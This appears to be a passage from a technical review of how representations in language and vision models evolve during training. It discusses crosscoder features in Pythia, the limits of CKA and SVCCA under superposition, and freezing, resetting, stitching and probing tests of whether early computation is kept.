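In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. The two phases also appeared in two more Pythia models trained from other seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

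Ge and colleagues report distributions rather than totals for the features that persisted, appeared or faded. Most features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, which means at least 20. The checkpoints are concentrated at the start of training, and only 19 come after step 2,000. Most of these features must therefore have been present by step 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through the run.

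That is good evidence that the set of features stabilised early, but weaker evidence that the features had reached their final form. The researchers counted a feature as present once its column passed a low threshold, and it could keep growing and rotating after that. Most features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they continued to rotate, though more slowly, for the rest of training. Rotation doesn't affect CKA or SVCCA if all the features rotate together, but if they rotate separately, the angles between them change and CKA can fall.

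Massive activations also appear around step 1,000 in Pythia 6.9B, so a jump in CKA at that point could come from them, from new features, or from both.

The features that form late differ in kind from those that form early. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a passage it has seen earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features tied to particular contexts. Much of that later period comes after the 20% mark, which is near step 29,000. Across 100 features of the smaller model, complexity as rated by another language model had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so more complex features tended to peak later, but only loosely. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports thresholds in training time and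 model size at which features for particular subjects emerge.

In the 160M model's first two layers, most features had existed since random initialization. These are also the layers whose ITDA dictionaries converged. The stability of these layers may therefore reflect how easily a random network separates tokens more than what the layers learned.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a model's last activations into predictions for each token. The matrix's ten largest directions moved most between steps 128 and 512. But one set of 256 directions, fitted to all checkpoints together, explained only 41% of the variance in Pythia 160M and 23% in Pythia 1B, while sparse dictionaries shared across the checkpoints explained 92% and 86%. The two methods didn't have equal budgets, and the paper analyzes weights, whereas CKA and SVCCA compare activations.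 Still, the result is a reason not to treat a few large directions that settle early as a summary of everything else.

### Change after accuracy has levelled off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features a model uses to choose the right verb form, as in "the farmer is" and not "the farmer are". Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then levelled off. Bayazit et al. trained a crosscoder on the middle layer after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training).

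To measure a feature's causal effect, one can set it to zero and see how far the model's preference shifts towards the wrong verb. With

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct}),$$

the effect is $m$ after the change minus $m$ before it. Testing 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and each feature's normal value. They then computed the share of a feature's effect that belongs to each checkpoint $c$:

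$$\text{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_k|\text{IE}_k|},$$

where $\text{IE}_c$ is its estimated effect at that checkpoint. As a check, they also zeroed the ten most important features individually for pairs of checkpoints. The shares ranked these features almost as the real interventions did, with an average rank correlation of 0.945 for Pythia.

The 4-billion and 286-billion checkpoints shared many of their 100 most important features, which fits their similar accuracy. The ten strongest features changed more between checkpoints, with 24 different features appearing across the top-ten lists.

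| Where the feature has most of its effect | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1B and 4B tokens | 4 | Words ending in "-ans" or "-ists" |
| 1B and 286B tokens | 3 | "man", "woman", line breaks |
| 4B and 286B tokens | 1 | No clear meaning |
| 4B tokens | 7 | Plural nouns for people, multi-word nouns |
| 286B tokens | 9 | Prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, names |

Of the 24 features, 16 have most of their effect at one checkpoint. Only eight of these have at least 96% of their effect there, and the other eight have between 62% and 90%. Some of the turnover is a change in how much the model relies on a feature it already had.

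Bayazit and colleagues describe a shift from features that detect specific tokens to more abstract ones. The people who labelled the features didn't know which checkpoint each belonged to. The shift isn't uniform, since two of the nine features at the end of training detect line breaks rather than abstract grammar.

The Pythia result also doesn't rule out early stabilisation. The 4-billion-token checkpoint is only 1.4% of the way through the run, so all of the later change could have happened before the 20% mark.

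BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, gives a better test because its middle checkpoint is 16% of the way through training (55 billion of 341 billion tokens). Accuracy had levelled off by then, yet six of the most important features had almost all their effect at the end of training. One detects punctuation, and the researchers found no clear meaning for the other five. Languages written in the Latin alphabet also shared more features at the end than at 55 billion tokens. This suggests that the features a model relies on can change well after the task looks learned. The researchers tracked the average cosine similarity of activations instead of CKA, so we don't know whether CKA was high over the same period.

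### Features that move between layers

In a vision transformer, a feature can also change layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint, using the CLS token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. They recorded each feature's activations over a set of images, then looked for the same pattern at other layers and checkpoints in two ways. They applied the original autoencoder there, and they searched for the best match among the features of the autoencoder trained there. The score was the higher of the two rank correlations.

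The layer in which a feature was easiest to detect often changed, mostly early in training. It moved towards the input more often than away from it. Deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than layers near the input, the reverse of bottom-up convergence.

CKA between a layer and its final state can't distinguish a feature that disappeared from one that moved to the next layer down, since either could produce a low score. A high score doesn't establish that two representations contain the same features, as Järve and colleagues point out.

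The reversed order may be specific to the CLS token. That token starts as the same vector for every image, and the first layers may add little information to it, so its features there could be faint and unstable. Sharon and Dar, who measured the output of whole blocks, found that most of a vision transformer's layers changed at the same time.

The matching rule is also lenient. A feature counts as present wherever its score exceeds half of its best score away from the starting point. If that best score is 0.2, anything above 0.1 counts. Picking the best of many candidates can produce such a score by chance. With 1,000 images and 5,000 unrelated features, the best correlation would typically be about 0.12.

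### When the dictionary creates the change

Ge and colleagues found three crosscoder features that all respond to repeated text, each present during a different stretch of training. The model may have had a single feature throughout, with slight changes in when it activated, but a simple count would record three features appearing and at least two vanishing. Larger dictionaries split the feature into more pieces. The researchers consider such splitting rare, but it mostly affects features that are active often, and these three contribute to induction.

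Training a dictionary twice on the same data can also give different features, according to earlier work cited by Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared networks trained from different seeds and found that predicting one network's dictionary features from the other's usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons. They suspect that the errors of the two dictionaries add up. A study that trains a separate dictionary for every checkpoint therefore needs the match between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint as another baseline.

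A crosscoder avoids the matching problem but doesn't capture everything in the activations. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia 1B's middle layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 after 1 billion tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The last increase makes perplexity about 70% higher. The reconstruction is therefore worst at the end of training, where one would look for late features.

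Dead features, which never become active, also take up space in the dictionary. That crosscoder had only 19, but one that compared OLMo 1B after 33 billion and about 3 trillion training tokens had 425. Even 425 is less than 3% of the dictionary, so poor reconstruction seems to be the bigger problem.

### The same features in different directions

Superposition can also distort the similarity scores themselves. Liu, Issa and colleagues write a layer's activations as $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ contains $n$ features and $A$ packs them into $m$ neurons. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with enough inputs

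$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(G_b^2)}},\qquad G=A^\top A.$$

The matrix $G$ contains the dot products between the features' directions. When two networks have the same features, only the packing affects the score. For unrelated random packings of $n$ features into $m$ neurons, CKA is about $m/(m+n)$, so two networks with 512 neurons each and the same 4,096 features would score about 0.11. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the pairs that shared all of them packed their features more tightly.

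Checkpoints from one run have related packings, so the effect should usually be smaller for them. But it could be large across step 1,000, where the Pythia features changed direction sharply. A wider layer has more room, so a similar rearrangement should lower its CKA less. Liu, Issa and colleagues suggest this as a reason why larger networks resemble each other more, and it might help explain why the larger Pythia models scored higher at 20% of training.

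The experimental evidence is less direct. Longon and colleagues trained toy networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds packed the same features differently. Comparing dictionary features instead of neurons improved the match between seeds for 16 and 32 neurons but worsened it for 8. In networks trained on photographs, it improved the match in both vision transformer layers and a deep ResNet-50 layer, but worsened it in an intermediate ResNet-50 layer. These scores came from pairing up individual units, which is much more sensitive to packing than CKA is.

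Liu, Issa and colleagues used linear regression and found a similar improvement between pretrained image models. But they trained the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features, which by itself favours a higher score.

The formula assumes that all features have equal variance, and unequal variances lead to the opposite error. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has roughly a thousandth of the variance of an equally strong feature active on one in ten. CKA squares the variances, so the rare feature gets about a millionth of the weight. Training could replace many rare features and hardly change CKA, as long as the common ones stayed the same. SVCCA would also miss the change if it fell in directions below the variance cut-off. Computing the scores on text in which the rare features are common, such as code for features that respond to code, would give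 them more weight in both scores.

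## Which tests show directly whether early computation is kept?

Researchers can stop a layer from training, restore earlier weights, or connect parts of two checkpoints, and then measure performance. These tests can help show whether the network still depends on what it computed earlier, or whether it could have performed well without the later changes. Similarity scores and feature dictionaries don't show this because they only describe how activations change.

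| Test | What researchers do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Stop updating a layer part-way through training | Later changes to the layer were unnecessary |
| Resetting | Put a layer's old weights into the finished network | The rest of the network can still use the old weights |
| Stitching | Join the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another through a small trained map | The upper layers can use the other representation after a simple conversion |
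| Fixed probe | Apply an old probe to a later checkpoint without retraining it | The information still lies along the same direction |
| Causal patching | Replace a component's activations and measure the effect | The network relies on that component |

### Freezing layers during training

Raghu and colleagues proposed freeze training because their SVCCA maps suggested that lower layers converge first. In a convolutional network with $L$ layers, they stopped updating layer $i$ after a fraction $i/L$ of the run. In a residual network, they did the same with whole blocks of layers. Frozen layers still process every image, but they need no gradients or updates. If all layers require the same amount of computation and the backward pass requires twice as much as the forward pass, this schedule reduces total computation by about a third.

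On average over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the frozen networks also seemed to do better on new images. Raghu and colleagues compare freezing to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer.

This shows that the lower layers didn't have to change any further, but not that they would have stayed the same without freezing. The layers above a frozen layer keep training, so they can adapt to whatever it computes. In an ordinary run, the lower layer might have kept changing, and the upper layers would have adapted to those changes instead. A drop in accuracy after freezing would have been clearer evidence, because it would show that the later changes mattered.

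A layer can pass a freezing test without having learned anything. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, kept most blocks of several residual networks at their random starting weights throughout training and trained only the rest. On CIFAR-10, the error of a 152-layer network rose only from 8.5% to 9.2%. On ImageNet, which is harder, its error rose from 31.7% to 35.8%, and that of a 50-layer network rose from 34.7% to 44.4%. A researcher who freezes a layer 20% of the way through training should therefore also do a run with that layer frozen from step 0. If both runs do equally well, the researcher can conclude little about what the layer learned in the first 20%.

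Freezing can also test how much data a layer needs. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained the first three and last three layers of an image classifier on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's. The middle layers needed the most data, which fits the guess that the images constrain the first layers and the labels constrain the last ones.

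*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* used freezing to find which layers were responsible for the benefit of its detour through next-word prediction. It scored the French model on eight medical tasks.

| Training | Average F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No detour | 58.9 |
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during the detour | 59.3 |
| Layers 8–14 frozen during the detour | 61.2 |
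| Layers 0–7 frozen only after the detour | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during the detour removed most of the benefit, while freezing the middle layers hardly mattered. This supports CKA, which had singled out the same lowest layers, but only when compared with the seed baseline. The experiment didn't include freezing the top seven layers. The lowest layers may also have taken over some of the middle layers' work when those were frozen.

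The last row comes closest to testing whether a network keeps its early changes. When the lowest layers stayed exactly as the detour to another task had left them and the rest of the model returned to its original task, the model scored 0.4 points lower.

The benefit was harder to locate in the finished model. On one diagnosis task, the model with the detour scored 39.9 and the one without it scored 32.8. Copying the detour model's lowest layers into the other model lowered its score to 31.9. Copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3, closing about a third of the gap. The lowest layers were necessary during training, but they didn't help a network whose other layers had developed without them.

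### Putting old weights back

Resetting avoids part of this problem, since all the weights come from one run. Zhang and colleagues took a fully trained network, returned one layer to its weights from an earlier checkpoint, left the other layers alone, and measured the test error without any retraining. With $\theta_d^t$ for the weights of layer $d$ after epoch $t$ and $T$ for the last epoch, they tested

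$$(\theta_1^T,\ \dots,\ \theta_{d-1}^T,\ \theta_d^t,\ \theta_{d+1}^T,\ \dots,\ \theta_D^T).$$

A layer is called "ambient" if resetting it barely hurts the network's performance and "critical" if the damage is large. The difference was usually stark, and resetting a critical layer often reduced accuracy to chance.

| Network | Tolerate their starting weights | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (handwritten digits) | All layers after the first | The first layer |
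| VGG, a plain convolutional network (CIFAR-10) | Layers near the output | Layers near the input |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | Most blocks | Mainly the first block of each stage |
| ResNet (ImageNet) | Fewer blocks, especially in small networks | The same blocks and some others |

In the 152-layer network, resetting one ordinary block raised the error on CIFAR-10 by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. In the 50-layer network on ImageNet, the error rose by an average of 3.8 points, and the size of the rise varied a lot between blocks.

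This result is compatible with bottom-up convergence, even though the upper layers are the ones that could have kept their starting weights in the simpler networks. CKA and SVCCA compare a layer's activations, which change whenever the layers below change, even if the layer's own weights stay the same. A reset tests only the layer's own weights, on input from fully trained layers below. An upper layer can therefore pass the reset test even if its activations are very different at the start and end of training.

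The fully connected network also shows that a layer can tolerate being reset to its starting weights and still be needed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced any layer's weights with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance. The other layers had apparently adapted to that layer's particular starting weights. Many residual blocks tolerated new random weights as well as their original ones, probably because the skip connection carries most of the signal past them.

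How far a layer's weights had moved did not reliably indicate whether the layer was critical. Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious link between the two in the fully connected network. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the same test to agents that learn by trial and error, says that later layers in Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers moved a long way but could still be reset to early weights with little harm to performance.

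Layers that passed when reset one at a time generally failed when reset together, although resetting alternate layers, up to half of a network, sometimes worked. So even if most layers pass individually, we can't conclude that most of the network had settled by that epoch. Resetting every layer at once restores the old checkpoint and its accuracy.

Tolerance also didn't always increase with training. In some versions of the 50-layer network, resetting many of the layers to their weights from after the first epoch hurt performance more than resetting them to their random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first epoch causes large changes that later training partly undoes.

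A failed reset is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a layer's activations rotate during training and the next layer adjusts to the rotation, restoring the first layer's old weights will break the network even though that layer carries the same information as before.

### Stitching two checkpoints together

Stitching allows for this by adding a small map between the old and new parts. Take the layers of network $B$ up to layer $\ell$, written $B_{\le\ell}$, and the layers of network $A$ above it, $A_{>\ell}$. Researchers freeze both parts and train only a simple map $s$ between them, usually a linear one. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

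$$\min_s\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal{L}(A),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a test set. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the lower layers costs at most 3 points of accuracy, which is much easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. The penalty is negative if the new lower layers are better than the old ones. Stitching also ignores activity that the upper layers don't use, such as the irrelevant noise that can lower CKA, because the map can simply discard it.

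Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of a ResNet-18 after 40, 80 and 160 epochs of training to its upper layers after 80 epochs. Lower layers from later in training worked better, even with upper layers that had never trained with them. Layers near the input converged faster, as in the SVCCA maps. This is probably the most direct support for bottom-up convergence, but it comes from one image classifier whose earliest checkpoint already had 40 epochs of training. The experiment also shows that the lower part of the network, taken as a whole, was still improving after epoch 80.

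A low stitching penalty between two checkpoints doesn't show that the network kept its early computation, because the network could have replaced it with something equally usable. Networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points, even though CKA between them could be very low. When the lower part was untrained, the penalty was high, but mostly at the deeper layers. Random layers near the input already do fairly well, so stitching has the same difficulty there as CKA.

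A more basic objection is that the map itself may be responsible for the high accuracy. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small residual networks could reach high accuracy even when the map fed a late layer's output into a much earlier position in another network. They suspected that the map was producing some other input that led the upper layers to the right answers, rather than recovering the representation those layers normally receive.

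Balogh and Jelasity (*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, 2024) tested this by comparing two ways of fitting the map, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had already distinguished. Task loss matching trains the map to make the stitched network accurate. Direct matching uses regression to make the converted activations as close as possible to those the upper part normally receives. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then checked how often each method identified the right layer as the most similar.

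| Method | Same layer, same network (ResNet / transformer) | Matching layer, another seed (ResNet / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% / 100% | 19% / 18% |

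Guessing would give about 13% for the ResNets and 8% for the transformers. With task loss matching, a layer often appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training the map caused this failure, because the map started from a direct match, which always passed that test. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the trained map tends to produce activations that are unlike any the upper part of the network normally receives but still lead to the right labels.

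Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching, so this objection applies to their training result too. Their comparison between epochs would be more convincing if they had fitted the map by direct matching.

Changing how the map is fitted doesn't always stop stitching from making different networks look similar. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. On ordinary images, this network did barely better than guessing. They stitched its lower layers to the upper layers of a normal classifier, using images with the pixel. In the deeper layers, the two networks looked highly similar under every standard way of fitting the map, although the normal classifier recognised objects and the other network relied on the pixel.

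Athanasiadis and colleagues' remedy is to create an artificial input for each training image by adjusting random noise until it produces almost the same activations as the image at the stitching point. They then train the map on these artificial inputs, with the upper network's own response to them as the target. If the two networks discard different information, the upper network responds differently to the artificial input and the original image, and the map can't reproduce both responses from nearly identical activations. With this training, similarity between the normal network and the pixel network quickly fell to the level of chance. However, one version of the method failed to find the trivial map from a large vision transformer to itself, and they tested only image classifiers.

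Neurons correspond between checkpoints of one run but not between seeds, so with checkpoints a researcher can use a simpler control and join the two parts without a map. This is the same as resetting all the lower layers at once. If the joined network works, its success can't be due to a map. If it works only with a map, the representation has changed, and the researcher still has to find out whether the map only rotates the activations or does more.

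### Carrying a probe forward

A fixed probe, trained at an early checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones, takes little compute and tests whether one particular kind of information still lies along the same direction. A probe retrained at each checkpoint can find the information even if that direction has changed.

The clearest test on pretraining checkpoints so far used a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. McCann's autoencoder from step 3,000 of Pythia 70M failed when applied to the model at the end of training, but worked much better after a rotation.

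Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) had more success with larger models in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They trained probes on the internal activations of OLMo 3 and Apertus to predict whether the model would solve a given problem. Probes trained on earlier checkpoints also worked reasonably well on later ones. However, the probes that worked best were small nonlinear networks that read several layers. On one OLMo checkpoint, such a probe averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.58 for a linear probe.

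That makes the result weak evidence for stable directions. A nonlinear probe can still work after some changes that would make a linear one fail. The probe may also have learned to recognise hard problems from their wording, and hard problems tend to stay hard from one checkpoint to the next.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides more evidence on what happens after pretraining. It compares the direction found by a linear probe at successive stages of OLMo training. The directions in three post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. The paper interprets this as post-training stabilising a direction that the base model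 already had. That seems right, but a 44-degree turn is large for a direction we would call unchanged.

*Represented but misread* (2026) also tests what the model does with the information. It applies probes for a text's authorship across base and post-trained models. The loss in sensitivity was small while the model was reading the text. Averaged over models, it never exceeded 0.15 standard deviations of the probe's scores at any depth. The largest loss in a single layer was 0.54 standard deviations, near the top of OLMo 2.

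The researchers then replaced one version's activations with the other's, at one layer and one group of tokens at a time. From the middle layers onwards, replacing the activations on the tokens after the text transferred the change in the model's answers. So post-training had left the representation of the text mostly intact and changed how the model used it. A CKA score computed only on the tokens of the text could easily miss the change in use.

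A fixed probe can fail even when training has left the information it reads in place. If the probe relied on a quirk of the examples it was trained on, a small shift in the representations could break it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore checks that its probe for true and false statements generalises within the original model before applying it to fine-tuned versions.

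### Do the layers that change most matter most?

A layer's score against an earlier checkpoint shows how much it changed but not how much the network relies on it. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning, using CKA and the change in its attention patterns.

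To measure importance, they gave the fine-tuned model an ordinary input and a corrupted one, for example a film review with the word "tedious" masked. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, they estimated how much the output would suffer if $u$ passed on its corrupted signal:

$$S_{u\to v}=\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle\nabla_{\mathbf{a}_v}\mathcal{L},\ \Delta\mathbf{a}_v\rangle\,\big|.$$

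Here $\Delta\mathbf{a}_v$ is the resulting change in the input to $v$, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's preference for the correct answer is to that input. They kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

For all models and tasks, CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly related to causal importance.

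The importance scores are approximations, so they were checked by actually replacing the signals on the top 400 connections, which lowered performance by 79–86%. Replacing the signals on 400 random connections lowered it by 44–67%, so the selected connections mattered more, but the model was sensitive to this kind of damage almost anywhere.

The largest CKA change appears where it does partly because Li and colleagues measured the residual stream, where changes can accumulate towards the output. If fine-tuning keeps using computation from pretraining, we would expect to find layers that are important but change little. But finding such a layer doesn't prove that its pretrained version would work just as well. Putting the layer's pretrained weights back into the fine-tuned model would test this.

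When two tasks relied on some of the same components, fine-tuning on one task usually damaged performance on the other. In the one intervention run during training, freezing the shared components improved performance on the second task in all nine reported combinations, by 2% to 84%. Changes to these components therefore seem to affect performance, although some of the improvement may come from training fewer weights.
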